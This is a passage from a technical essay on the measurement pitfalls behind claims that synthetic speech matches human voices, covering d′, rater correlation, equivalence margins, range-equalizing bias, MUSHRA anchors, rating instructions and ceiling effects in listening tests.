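The formula for the triangle test assumes that each person either always notices the difference or never does. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calls this assumption almost always unreasonable. Most people sometimes hear or taste a small difference and sometimes miss it. The estimated proportion of people who can tell also changes with the question the experimenter asks, which should not happen if the proportion described a fixed group.

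*Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (Frijters, 1980) showed this with smells. Eighteen people sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in linalyl acetate, a scented compound. Each set contained a standard strength and one of six others. On different occasions, Frijters asked which strip was the odd one, the strongest or the weakest. For the most diluted of the six, about 56% of answers were right when people looked for the odd strip, 80% for the strongest and 91% for the weakest. By the formula, 33%, 69% or 86% of people could tell the difference, depending on the question, though the participants and the smells were the same.

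This happens because a person's impression of the same smell varies from one sniff to the next. People pick the strongest strip correctly whenever the stronger smell makes the strongest impression. They pick the odd one correctly only when the two identical strips seem more like each other than either seems like the third, and the variation often prevents this. d′, the measure used earlier for "human or machine?" answers, allows for the difference between the tasks. It is the distance between the average impressions that two samples make, divided by how much each impression varies. When Frijters converted all the answers to d′, its relation to concentration was much the same for both questions.

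*Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2024) gives the number of right answers that corresponds to a d′ of about 1 in several tasks. The table adds the proportion who "can tell", calculated with the guessing formula.

| Task | Right answers in 100 | Proportion who "can tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the odd one of three | 42 | 13% |
| Pick the strongest of three | 64 | 46% |
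| Pick the stronger of two | 76 | 52% |

The same d′ also describes a panel that accepts 90 of 100 genuine samples and 61 of 100 that are not genuine. For voices, that would be a human fooling rate of 61%. A developer could therefore report any of these results about the same voice, and "only 13% of people could tell" sounds much closer to parity than "listeners picked the machine three times out of four".

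The tasks also differ in precision. For 100 answers at this level, the variance of the estimate of d′ is about 0.099 for the odd-one-out task, or triangle test, and 0.028 for picking the strongest of three. The triangle test would therefore need about three and a half times as many answers to estimate d′ equally precisely. It makes sense when nobody knows how two recipes might differ. When the question is whether a voice sounds like a machine, asking listeners to pick the machine is more likely to reveal a difference.

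Bi and Kuesten run the equivalence test directly on d′. The analyst fixes a limit, assumes that the true d′ is at least that large, and claims similarity only if the estimate is far enough below the limit, given the estimate's variance. This test does not assume a fixed group of people who can tell the difference, and the experimenter can set a limit that does not depend on the task.

### A thousand ratings from twenty people

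All of these calculations assume that each answer is independent evidence. But in a listening test, one person usually rates many clips, and some people are generous while others are harsh. If a listener gives everything a 4.5, their fortieth rating adds little information about the voice.

If a test collects n ratings, m from each listener, and the correlation between two ratings by the same listener is ρ, a common estimate of the effective number of independent ratings is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 20 listeners giving 50 ratings each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 170 independent ones.

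In *MOS vs. AB* (2023), Camp, Kenter and colleagues reran 113 of Google's own listening tests with the same clips and questions. Each test had roughly 1,000 clips and one rating per clip. If the usual standard errors were right, the mean opinion scores should have moved by about 0.024 between the two runs. They moved by 0.068 on average, 2.83 times as much. The factor was smaller for comparison ratings, at 1.67, probably because each listener judges both voices in a pair, so a harsh listener is harsh about both.

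The researchers then estimated the error by drawing listeners at random, each with all their ratings, instead of drawing single ratings. The predicted movement was 0.069 for mean opinion scores and 0.045 for comparison ratings, against an actual 0.050. To check the improvement, they also shuffled the ratings among imaginary listeners who each had as many ratings as a real one. The error estimates fell back to their usual values, which were too small, so the larger estimates had come from the similarity of each person's own ratings. In general, the fewer the listeners, the larger the true error.

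When standard errors are too small, analysts are too quick to report a difference. Li and colleagues reported that listeners rated StyleTTS 2 above its human narrator, with a p-value of 0.021. If their calculation treated all ratings as independent, and if Google's factor of 1.67 applied to their standard error, the corrected p-value would be about 0.17, which is not significant.

If a developer defines parity as the absence of a significant difference, correcting an error estimate that is too small makes parity easier to claim, because a larger error makes every difference less significant. But in an equivalence test, the same correction widens the interval and makes parity harder to claim. In the audio equalisation study, an error 1.67 times as large would widen the interval to between −0.07 and +0.30, and it would no longer fit inside the margin of ±0.25. An equivalence test that uses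 too small an error can therefore produce a false claim of parity.

### "As good as" and "unsurpassed"

Advertisers have had to distinguish between such claims because competitors challenge them. The American standards organisation ASTM's *Standard Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (2022) separates three kinds. A superiority claim ("tastes better than brand X") needs evidence that people prefer the product. An equivalence claim ("tastes as good as brand X") needs evidence that neither product is better by enough to matter in practice. An unsurpassed claim ("no other product is better than ours") needs evidence only that the rival is not better. The 2025 edition keeps separate sections on the statistics for each.

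Statisticians call a test of an unsurpassed claim a non-inferiority test. It uses only the lower half of the equivalence test, so the analyst checks only that the bottom of the interval lies above the negative margin. ASTM notes that it may need fewer respondents. Castura describes a company that would be satisfied to match a big competitor. An equivalence test is wrong for this company because the company would fail the test if it clearly won.

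Many developers who say that a voice is "as good as" a human one probably mean that it is at least as good, which ASTM calls an unsurpassed claim. If listeners strongly prefer the machine, the results support that claim but not a claim of equivalence. The claim that a voice "cannot be told from a human" resembles one of ASTM's examples of overall equivalence, "You'll never know the difference between us and brand X," and requires a test of whether people can tell the two apart.

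ASTM allows an advertiser to test the unsurpassed claim first and, if it holds, test equivalence or superiority without raising the standard of proof. This works because every result that supports the stronger claims also supports the unsurpassed one. ASTM requires a stricter threshold for each claim when a developer tests several unrelated claims and advertises whichever ones succeed. For example, if separate tests of naturalness, likeness to the speaker and clarity each carry a 5% risk of error, the risk of at least one false claim can reach about 14%. No adjustment is necessary if the developer promises to claim parity only when all three succeed, which ASTM also permits.

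In either case, the advertiser must settle the claim's wording and the analysis plan before collecting data. ASTM treats a claims test as a way to confirm a claim already stated, and it distrusts results for subgroups that nobody planned to examine. If fewer people complete the test than planned, the researchers must explain why the smaller number is still enough, so they can't benefit from no-shows as in Castura's example.

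### Who should choose the margin

An equivalence claim is only as meaningful as its margin, which researchers can't derive from statistics alone. Campbell and Gustafson explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that if the margin is too small, researchers will rarely be able to show equivalence even when it holds, and if it is too large, the claim is meaningless. Researchers are usually expected to fix the margin before seeing any data, since otherwise they could set it just beyond whatever difference they found.

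Researchers often choose the margin for equivalence by convention. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared lessons read by synthetic voices with an instructor's recorded lesson, and used a margin of ±0.5 on a five-point scale because that is a tenth of the scale. The differences on all four main ratings fell inside it. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to justify the margin by the smallest difference that matters for learning. They also note that participants were recalling a video from about two months earlier and that the lessons covered different content, so the test could not isolate the effect of the voice.

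A margin of half a point for equivalence is generous in speech research. Listeners preferred the human speaker to Tacotron 2 by 0.27 ± 0.16 in paired comparisons, so with a margin of ±0.5 on that scale, the 2017 system would have counted as equivalent to a person. Margins on d′ can be just as permissive. To illustrate their method, Bi and Kuesten declare two samples similar with an estimated d′ of 2.49 and a limit of 3, although someone comparing such samples side by side would identify the stronger one about 96% of the time. The example is there to show the arithmetic, but a developer could use the same limit without breaking any statistical rule.

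Castura recommends setting the margin according to what matters in use, and it can differ in each direction. If a product is meant to be slightly bitter, for example, the maker might accept a drop of six points in bitterness but a rise of only three. For voices, the people affected by the difference are better placed to set the margin than the developer, who gains from a wide one. The pharmacy in the earlier example could set a margin for misheard doses and accept a voice that callers recognise as synthetic. A bank that relies on staff to notice cloned voices would want evidence that d′ was well above zero.

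In advertising, the company that makes a claim also chooses how to test it, but a competitor can run its own test and challenge the result before an industry body or a court. Claims of human parity seldom face such a challenge, because the competitor is people in general. A developer can partly make up for this by publishing the confidence interval along with the verdict, so that readers can apply their own margin. In the audio equalisation study, for example, the interval reaches +0.229, so the two models would not pass with a margin of 0.2 points.

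## How far does a rating depend on the other samples, the scale and the instructions?

A margin of 0.2 or 0.5 points is only meaningful if a point represents the same difference in quality in every test. But that difference changes with the other samples in the test, the words beside each step of the scale, and what the researchers ask listeners to pay attention to. Changing any of these can move the same synthetic voice's score closer to the human baseline or further from it.

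### The company a voice keeps

Listeners tend to use the whole scale, whatever range of quality they hear. If a test includes a buzzing old synthesizer, a good modern voice and a recorded actor, the synthesizer gets the low ratings and the modern voice ends up near the actor. If the panel hears only the actor and several good modern voices, the weakest of those voices will get many of the low ratings. Audio researchers call this range-equalizing bias. Zielinski and colleagues compare the rating scale to a rubber ruler in their review of biases in listening tests.

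In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured how much a sample's rating depends on the other samples in the test. They started with existing ratings for 187 sources of speech, mostly synthetic voices from more than a decade of research, along with some human recordings. Each of the 304 listeners in the original test had heard all 187 sources. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the sources by score, kept the top 93, and had new listeners rate the same recordings from only those sources. They then repeated the test with the top 46, 23 and 11 sources. Nobody took part in more than one test, and each listener heard about 180 clips, whichever test they took.

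In the original test, none of the top 11 sources received a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The table shows the largest fall in any source's score from the original test, and how the top 11, which form 55 pairs, compared with one another. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was the same as in the original test, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Sources in the test | Largest fall in score | Pairs in the top 11 that differed significantly | Rank correlation with the original order |
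|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

The synthesizer whose score fell by 1.28 points came from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, since a source chosen for its high score probably owed part of that score to chance. But chance error in an average of 304 ratings is only about 0.06 points. The original and new panels also differed, but the synthesizer lost a further 0.39 points between the test with 23 sources and the test with 11, and the researchers recruited listeners in the same way for both. For comparison, scores in Google's repeated tests moved by 0.07 points on average.

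Ratings did not depend entirely on the other samples. Listeners in the smallest test still gave more high ratings than low ones, although they had heard none of the poor systems, so they must have already had some idea of what good speech sounds like. Scores for the best sources also changed little. The largest rise in any new test was 0.15, for a professional audiobook narrator.

This bias matters for parity claims because it affects good voices unequally. When the poor systems were removed from the test, ratings of the weaker good voices fell, in some cases by a point or more, while ratings of the best stayed roughly the same. A developer who adds poor systems to a test can therefore bring a synthetic voice closer to the human score. Developers have an innocent reason to add them, which is to show how far their system has advanced on older ones.

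The effect on significance tests is just as large. Among the top 11 sources, only two of the 55 pairs differed significantly in the original test, but 25 did when the test included only those 11. Five of the 11 were human recordings and six were machines, so at least 28 of the 30 machine–human pairs showed no significant difference in the original test. A developer could have reported any of those 28 as parity.

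The correction for multiple comparisons may explain part of the increase. If the researchers applied it to every pair in a test, a difference in the original had to meet a threshold set for 17,391 pairs. More data does not explain the increase, because the test with 93 sources separated 11 pairs with only 128 ratings per source, fewer than half as many as the original.

Cooper and Yamagishi describe the paired comparison as the extreme case of narrowing the range of systems in a test. This may help explain why Tan and colleagues found that VITS matched the LJSpeech narrator when listeners rated clips singly, but that listeners preferred the narrator when they heard the two in pairs.

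### Why scores from different tests cannot be compared

If a score depends on the other samples in a test, it cannot be compared with scores from a test that used different samples. King says that comparing results from separate listening tests is generally incorrect, and that systems should be compared within the same test. He also finds that researchers still quote mean opinion scores as if they were absolute values.

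Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, whose published score was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They stress that the listeners, sentences and training data all differed, so the scores cannot show that the voice got worse. But they suspect that researchers have unintentionally been testing a narrower range of quality, because the systems in a typical test get better each year.

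More direct evidence comes from a study they cite, which retested three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge beside four modern neural ones. The three older systems each scored about a point lower than before. A significant difference between two of them disappeared, probably because listeners now needed the upper part of the scale for the neural systems.

Human recordings have no fixed score. The LJSpeech narrator averaged 4.58 in one developer's test and 3.81 in another's, so a developer cannot establish parity by matching a human score from a different test. In 2008, the organisers of the Blizzard Challenge began entering the same benchmark systems every year to track progress. Repeating a system can show that scores have shifted between tests, but it does not provide a way to convert scores from one test to another, because the shift varies between systems. In Cooper and Yamagishi's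 experiment, one source's score fell by more than a point while another's rose slightly.

King applies this criticism to VALL-E 2, whose developers claimed human parity "for the first time". He objects that the claim rests on scores other researchers reported from many different tests. That is a good objection to "for the first time", which requires a comparison with every earlier system. It is weaker against the parity claim itself, because Microsoft's own panel compared the system directly with human recordings.

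### What anchors can and cannot fix

MUSHRA's two standard anchors, copies of the original with the high frequencies removed, help to stabilise the scale. Their cut-offs, 3.5 and 7 kilohertz, match the circuits that broadcasters use for staff coordination and commentary respectively, so engineers already know these levels of quality. Because every trial includes a very dull version, listeners have something to rate at the bottom of the scale, and a good system is less likely to be rated there just because it is the weakest of a strong group.

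Anchors reduce the bias without removing it. In an experiment described by Cooper and Yamagishi, Zielinski and colleagues kept the anchors of a MUSHRA test the same and changed the mix of other samples. Scores still moved, depending on whether the test contained more good or more poor samples. The ITU acknowledges in its MUSHRA standard that listeners grade each version against the others in the trial as well as against the reference. It also requires training that exposes listeners to the full range of faults in the test. This gives them a common scale, but one specific to that test, so the ITU warns against using additional anchors to rescale results from one test to another.

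Because the choice of anchor can shift the scores, the ITU wants anchors to resemble the faults of the systems under test. If a codec makes cymbals sound watery and the anchor is a muffled recording, listeners have to decide how annoying one fault is compared with the other, and they will disagree because their tastes differ. An anchor with a known amount of wateriness gives them a closer comparison.

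An annex to the standard gives criteria for a better anchor. It should sound more like the test systems than the standard filtered versions do, and it should lead listeners to spread their ratings of those systems over more of the scale without changing the systems' order much. The lower and middle anchors should score about 20 to 30 points apart.

The standard anchors are poorly suited to tests of synthetic speech. A muffled recording of an actor still has the actor's timing, stress and breathing, which a synthetic voice is likely to get wrong. It also sounds so different from a clean synthetic voice that it can have the same effect as the poor systems in Cooper and Yamagishi's original test, with listeners rating it at the bottom of the scale and placing the synthetic voices and the human recording close together at the top. An older synthesizer reading the same sentence, or a human recording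 with its pauses moved, would probably be a more useful anchor.

### MUSHRA without the reference or the anchors

The ITU complains in its MUSHRA standard that people often use the name for tests that have no reference or anchors. A recent example is *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Facto, a method that turns speech into a sequence of compact units that a language model can learn to produce. The paper compares voices generated with Facto and with two rival methods. Its results table presents "MUSHRA scores" for naturalness, but an appendix describes the test as a "MUSHRA-like test without reference or anchor", in which listeners read the sentence and rated several versions of it from 0 to 100.

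The best version of Facto scored 65.5, but listeners did not rate a human recording for naturalness, so the score does not show how close Facto came to human speech. A reader familiar with the ITU method would wrongly assume that a human recording in the same test had scored near 100. Van Niekerk and colleagues do not claim parity, and they gave listeners a written guide in which 80 to 100 meant that a clip sounded like a real human and 60 to 80 meant mostly natural with minor robotic elements. These descriptions partly serve as anchors, but each listener has to imagine the examples.

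Separate listening tests covered two settings of each method, 12.5 and 25 units of speech per second. One rival, FocalCodec, scored 62.1 at the lower setting and 57.6 at the higher one. The two scores appear in the same column, but they came from different listeners and were given alongside different competing samples, so the drop is poor evidence that the higher setting made the voice less natural.

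### Rewarding likeness instead of naturalness

Leaving out the reference can be sensible for speech. In a standard MUSHRA test, listeners judge "basic audio quality", which covers every difference they detect between a version and the reference. Listeners who follow that instruction must mark down a natural reading if it stresses a different word from the reference.

Varadhan and colleagues blamed this "reference-matching bias" for high MUSHRA scores among voices that rarely passed as human. It raises the score of a system that copies the actor's voice and the sound of the studio, even if its pauses are odd, and lowers the score of a system with natural delivery but a slightly different voice.

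Van Niekerk and colleagues tested naturalness and likeness separately and found that the two can differ widely. In the likeness tests, listeners heard a reference clip and rated how closely each version matched its speaker and recording conditions. At 12.5 units per second, FocalCodec and the best version of Facto scored 62.1 and 65.5 on naturalness, but 16.8 and 78.9 on likeness. If listeners had heard a reference and received only a vague request to rate quality, the gap between the two systems could have been almost anywhere from 3 to 62 points, depending on how much each listener cared about the match.

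A developer who wants to compare the naturalness of synthetic and human speech could include the human recording in the trial without labelling it. Listeners could then compare the other samples with a human voice without being told to treat it as the standard, though they would still need a clear question to answer.

### How the question changes the answer

*Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023) tested how the instructions given to raters affect their ratings. It used 50 sentences from LJSpeech, each as the narrator's recording and as synthetic speech from Tacotron 2, FastSpeech 2 and VITS. Four groups of nine Americans, all native English speakers, rated the same 200 clips on a five-point scale, each group with different instructions.

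One group rated how natural, or "human-sounding", each clip was, with a one-word label such as "good" or "fair" beside each number. A second group answered the same question with fuller labels, such as "somewhat natural speech" for 4. A third rated the level of distortion, from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". A fourth had the fuller naturalness labels and was also asked to consider fluency, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), intonation, distortion and noise.

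| Instructions | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human narrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, one-word labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Naturalness, fuller labels | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Naturalness, with a list of features | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

VITS ranked first among the machines in two of the tests, second in one and last in the other. Its score ranged over a full point, while Tacotron 2's stayed within 0.13. The narrator's score ranged from 3.89 to 4.57, although the recordings were identical. If a developer had taken VITS's score from the distortion test and the narrator's from either of the last two naturalness tests, VITS would have appeared to match or beat her, with 3.98 against 3.96 or 3.89. In the distortion test itself, she scored 0.59 higher than VITS.

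Each group had only nine people, so not all of the variation comes from the instructions. In another part of Chiang and colleagues' study, nine people living in the United States rated the same clips with the fuller naturalness labels, and their scores differed from those in the table by 0.02 to 0.25. That group rated VITS above Tacotron 2, by 3.12 to 3.02, while the table has VITS below it. Some of the changes in order therefore probably reflect who was in each group. The rise of VITS on the distortion question is too large to explain that way, and it makes sense because a voice can have a clean signal and an unconvincing delivery.

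One sentence of background may affect ratings. Cooper and Yamagishi told their listeners that every voice was computer-generated, though five of the top 11 sources were people. Listeners who believe this may hear an actor's hesitation as a software defect, while those who expect both people and machines may hear it as a sign of a person.

### Labels and half points

The words on the scale also distort scores. Averaging treats the step from "fair" to "good" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent". According to the review by Zielinski and colleagues, people do not perceive the words as evenly spaced, and the spacing may vary by language. Scores from tests in different languages may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the voices.

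Rating scales also differ in the size of their steps. ITU tests usually use one-point steps, but Google's Tacotron 2 raters could use half points. A listener who hears a trivial flaw in an otherwise excellent clip has to choose between 4 and 5 with one-point steps, but can give 4.5 with half points. Whether half points raise or lower the average depends on how many of these listeners would otherwise have given a 5. Cooper and Yamagishi list step size as one reason the Tacotron 2 scores are not comparable, but leave measuring its effect to later work.

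The ITU has a standard for this, *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016), but speech papers often leave out the information readers need to interpret a score. Chiang and colleagues checked 80 papers from Interspeech 2022, a leading speech conference, and found that 51 did not report the instructions given to listeners and nine used half-point steps. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most did not report the labels, steps or instructions, and that those that did had used different ones. It was often unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality, and that kind of difference moved VITS's score by up to a point.

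### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

Defenders of rating tests often argue that the order of systems within one test is steadier than their scores. Some organisers have designed their competitions accordingly. King notes that the main results of the VoiceMOS Challenge, in which teams write software to predict listeners' ratings, concern whether the software ranks systems correctly, not whether it predicts their exact scores.

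The defence holds for systems that are far apart. The three older Blizzard systems scored a point lower when they were rated alongside modern ones, but their order did not change. In Cooper and Yamagishi's study, the two pairs in the top 11 that differed significantly in the original test kept their order in every later test.

The order of close competitors is unreliable. The rank correlation for the top 11 fell from 0.83 to 0.31 as the field narrowed, and the original test had not separated the sources that changed places. When researchers re-analysed the ratings from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, the order also changed with the number of listeners and sentences they included, and the set of significant differences became stable only at 30 listeners. This is another reason to distrust the order of the machines in groups of nine.

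Parity claims concern close competitors by definition, so the defence is weakest where developers need it most. A ranking also leaves out the size of the gap. The LJSpeech narrator came first under all four sets of instructions, which is good evidence that listeners preferred her to the three machines, but her lead over the best machine varied from 0.59 to 0.88 points. If the parity margin had been 0.7 points, her lead on the same recordings would have been within it under one set of instructions and outside it under the other three.

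Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers who want to distinguish between good systems to keep the range of quality in the test small, and to expect the weakest system to score much lower than it would in a test that included worse ones. The organisers of the 2023 Blizzard Challenge similarly tested in several stages to make finer distinctions among the best systems.

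## What can a rating scale no longer show when scores are near the top?

When a test contains only good voices, listeners spread their ratings out, but they cannot rate a clip above 5. If most clips already get a 5, a better voice cannot score much higher, so its lead over the next voice shrinks. This ceiling effect matters most to developers who compare their best synthetic voices with studio recordings, because both may score near the top.

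### Equal gaps in quality, unequal gaps in score

A simple model shows how much the scale can hide. Suppose that listeners' impressions of a voice follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A listener gives a 5 if the impression is above 0, a 4 if it lies between −1 and 0, a 3 between −2 and −1, a 2 between −3 and −2, and a 1 below that. If the average impression is μ, the expected mean opinion score (MOS) is

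MOS = 1 + Φ(μ + 3) + Φ(μ + 2) + Φ(μ + 1) + Φ(μ)

Φ(x) is the area under the normal curve to the left of x. Each Φ term is the probability that an impression passes one of the four cut-points, and each cut-point passed adds one point to the grade. The table compares two pairs of voices, with the voices in each pair half a unit apart.

| Position on the scale | Average impressions | Scores | Difference in score | Listeners who give a 5 |
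|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top | 1.5 and 1.0 | 4.93 and 4.82 | 0.11 | 93% and 84% |
| In the middle | −1.25 and −1.75 | 3.24 and 2.76 | 0.48 | 11% and 4% |

Ratings near the top also vary less because nearly everyone gives a 5, so the developer loses less statistical power than you would expect from the table. With independent ratings and the usual 5% significance threshold, the developer needs about 185 ratings of each voice near the top to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, compared with about 70 in the middle.

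The ceiling is a bigger problem in an equivalence test whose margin is set in points. The study of synthetic lessons used a margin of half a point. If the human voice has an average impression of 1.5 units, a machine's can be about 1.3 units lower before its score is half a point below the human's, whereas in the middle of the scale a gap of about half a unit is enough. With a 1.3-unit gap, listeners who heard the two side by side would prefer the human about 83% of the time, yet their scores would differ by no more than the margin.

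The scale can even reverse the ranking of two voices. Suppose the human voice has an average impression of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a less consistent machine voice has an average of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2. The human scores 4.82 and the machine 4.52, because the machine's worst clips lower its score while its best clips can earn no more than a 5. The example is realistic, since King describes the newest speech systems as less stable than older ones.

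Researchers who study media quality use models of this kind, and *Generalised Score Distribution* (2022) describes one. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating grades as ordinary numbers can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse their direction, and that averaging several ratings does not help. They recommend fitting such a model to the grades instead. A fitted model can estimate the true size of a gap, but it cannot add information that listeners did not give. In the earlier example, the comparison depends on the seven or so listeners in 100 who rated one voice below 5 and the 16 who rated the other below 5.

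### The broadcasters' warning

The ITU warns about MUSHRA tests in which most scores fall between 80 and 100, and gives three likely causes: inexperienced listeners, items that are too easy for the systems, and a test that does not suit the systems. The test may be unsuitable because the systems' faults are too small for it, in which case the experimenter can use the stricter BS.1116 procedure. All three causes lie in the experiment, so the experimenter should check them before concluding that every system is excellent.

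The rule does not cover five-point ratings, but 80 converts to roughly 4.2 on that scale. By this conversion, the scores behind the earlier parity claims for Tacotron 2 and NaturalSpeech, all above 4.5, were well inside the rule's warning range.

Scores vary more in two later tests. In *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), 200 listeners rated 20 voice-cloning systems released between 2022 and 2024 on audiobooks, noisy recordings, YouTube speech and children's conversations. In *Iterate to Differentiate* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trained raters scored 11 newer or widely used systems separately for naturalness, likeness to the speaker and accuracy of the words. The table compares these results with those of Varadhan and colleagues' MUSHRA test.

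| What listeners rated | Human recordings | Machine voices | Machine voices in the warning zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSHRA score, conversational speech (2025) | 74.8 | 49.0–85.4 | 2 of 7 |
| Naturalness, 20 systems (2025) | 3.70 | 1.98–3.41 | 0 of 20 |
| Naturalness, 11 systems (2026) | – | 3.81–4.30 | 2 of 11 |
| Likeness to the speaker, same 11 systems | – | 3.48–4.55 | 10 of 11 |
| Accuracy of the words, same 11 systems | – | 4.75–4.88 | 11 of 11 |

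Researchers often describe MOS tests as saturated. *Position* (2025), a call for more responsible evaluation of synthetic speech, argues that a ceiling effect hides the differences between strong systems, and Cooper and colleagues warn reviewers of speech papers about the same problem. The table supports this for accuracy and likeness. For naturalness, 11 of the strong systems score within half a point of each other, but their scores cluster around 4 rather than 5.

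An average below the top of the scale can hide a ceiling effect. A score of 4.0 may mean that everyone gave a 4, or that half the panel gave a 5 and half gave a 3. If the half that gave 5s did so for both the machine and the human, their ratings can't show a difference between the two. A developer could make this visible by publishing the share of 5s along with the average.

*TTSDS2* also shows how much a tie with human recordings can depend on the test. It reports that three of its 20 systems had previously been reported to score within 0.05 of human recordings, and four to score above them. In its own test, every system scored at least 0.29 below the recordings. Commercial voices have since done better, at least in whether listeners take them for human.

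### No difference to hear, or no room to record it

When two voices tie near the top of a rating scale, listeners may hear no difference between them, or they may hear one that the scale gives them no way to express. A different test on the same clips can show that listeners do hear a difference. For example, VITS tied with the LJSpeech narrator when listeners rated clips one at a time, but lost to her when they compared clips in pairs.

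*The impact of stress and boundary information* (Tånnander, Gustafson and Edlund, 2025) shows that win rates can also hit a ceiling. The study trained seven Swedish versions of Tacotron 2 that differed in how much detail about pronunciation the input text contained. Twenty-eight native speakers heard four readings of a sentence at a time, drawn from these versions and a professional speaker, and chose the ones they liked most and least. On sentences full of rare words, the human beat the weakest version an estimated 98% of the time, and the best version beat that same weakest version 95% of the time. Those figures make the best version look almost equal to the human, but the human beat it 71% of the time in direct comparison. Tånnander and colleagues call the near tie "a textbook ceiling effect, not a sign of true parity".

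The figures are consistent when converted to odds. Winning 98% of the time means odds of 49 to 1, and winning 95% means 19 to 1, so the human's odds were about 2.6 times as good. Winning 71% of direct comparisons means odds of about 2.4 to 1, nearly the same advantage.

To show that a rating scale has reached its ceiling, a listening test also needs a recording with a deliberate fault, such as a slightly damaged copy of the human recording. If the panel gives the copy and the original the same score, a tie between the original and the machine is weak evidence that the machine matches human performance.

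The two commercial voices that passed as human in Varadhan and colleagues' study come closest to a real ceiling. Even so, listeners in the MUSHRA test scored them 5.6 and 10.6 points above the actors, so they evidently heard some difference, but it was no longer evidence that the voices were artificial.

### What the remedies achieve

An experimenter can switch to a scale with finer steps and a visible standard of comparison. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) used 100 clean recordings and several speech codecs to compare ordinary five-point ratings, standard MUSHRA and a variant in which listeners rate one system at a time between a fixed anchor and the original. In one test of four codecs, all three methods separated four of the six pairs, but only the two MUSHRA methods separated a fifth. The five-point ratings did worse even with eight ratings per clip, while the other methods needed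 only about six.

With four stronger codecs and a better-quality anchor, the five-point ratings did not distinguish any codec from the one closest to it in score. The MUSHRA methods spread the codecs out more, though they too were less able to detect differences at the very top. Lechler and Balić took the standard MUSHRA result as the truth, so the study mainly shows which method agrees with MUSHRA. The advantage of the MUSHRA methods may be smaller for synthetic voices, which have no original to match.

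Paired comparisons avoid the top of the scale because the listener only has to say which voice is better. In the model, the better of two voices half a unit apart wins about 64% of the time, whether they are near the top or in the middle, and about 100 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Camp and colleagues reran Google's listening tests for 40 pairs of voices. Comparison scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.975, while differences between separate MOS tests had a correlation of 0.835. When the researchers paired the voices at random, which made the voices in a pair less alike, the MOS correlation rose to 0.945. Separate ratings were therefore less reliable for similar voices, which are the ones that matter in a parity claim.

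Paired comparisons do not always detect more differences than single ratings. In *TTSDS2*, a system called Vevo scored 0.34 below the human recordings in single ratings, a clear difference, but 0.08 above them in pairs, which is within the margin of error of 0.18. The scores were far from the top of the scale, so single ratings could still show a difference. Each page of five clips also included a real recording, so the recordings received many more ratings than any one system.

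Best-worst choices, the method of the Swedish study, produce more comparisons from fewer clips. Picking the best and worst of four readings settles five of the six possible pairs, so the 28 listeners supplied 3,360 pairwise results from 672 trials. Ordinary pairs would have required two and a half times as many clips. It is less certain that the method is also more sensitive. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, used clips from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and judged single ratings, pairs and best-worst choices broadly equally valid, though listeners liked the best-worst test less. Kayyar Lakshminarayana, Dittmar and colleagues, in *Subjective Evaluation of Text-to-Speech Models*, asked listeners to eliminate voices from worst to best, and the results were comparable to ordinary ratings. Neither experiment was a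 hard test of whether comparisons help when scores are crowded near the top, because one used decade-old systems and the other used a single system at different stages of training, so their scores were probably more spread out.

Harder items can reveal faults that easy ones don't. In the Swedish study, the best version beat the weakest 84% of the time on all sentences and 95% of the time on those with rare words. But the human's win rate against the best version barely changed, from 70% to 71%, so that version's remaining disadvantage was probably in its delivery.

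Shen, Wu and colleagues made the task harder in a more artificial way, by having each system clone a voice and then repeatedly clone its own output, for ten rounds in all. The range of naturalness scores widened from 3.81–4.30 to 1.31–3.79. The ranking also changed, with IndexTTS2 falling from first to sixth and F5-TTS from fourth to tenth. A wider spread alone therefore does not show that a test has recovered the differences hidden by the first one. Repeated cloning measures how well a system copes with its own errors, which a caller hearing one clip may never notice, and the researchers acknowledge that it favours stability over expressiveness.

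Rating each fault separately can reveal a weakness that an overall score hides. CosyVoice, one of the 11 systems, scored 3.93 for naturalness in the first round, only slightly below the middle of the group, but 3.48 for likeness to the speaker, where every other system scored at least 4.35. A separate scale helps only if the systems differ on it, and for accuracy all 11 were within 0.13 points of one another.

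### Do automatic predictors have the same ceiling?

Many developers now replace some or all of the listeners with a MOS predictor, a neural network trained on clips and people's ratings of them. It estimates the score of a new clip in a fraction of a second. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a competition, founded in 2022, that encourages such software because listening tests are slow and expensive. Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to call the result a "predicted MOS" because it is not an average of listeners' opinions.

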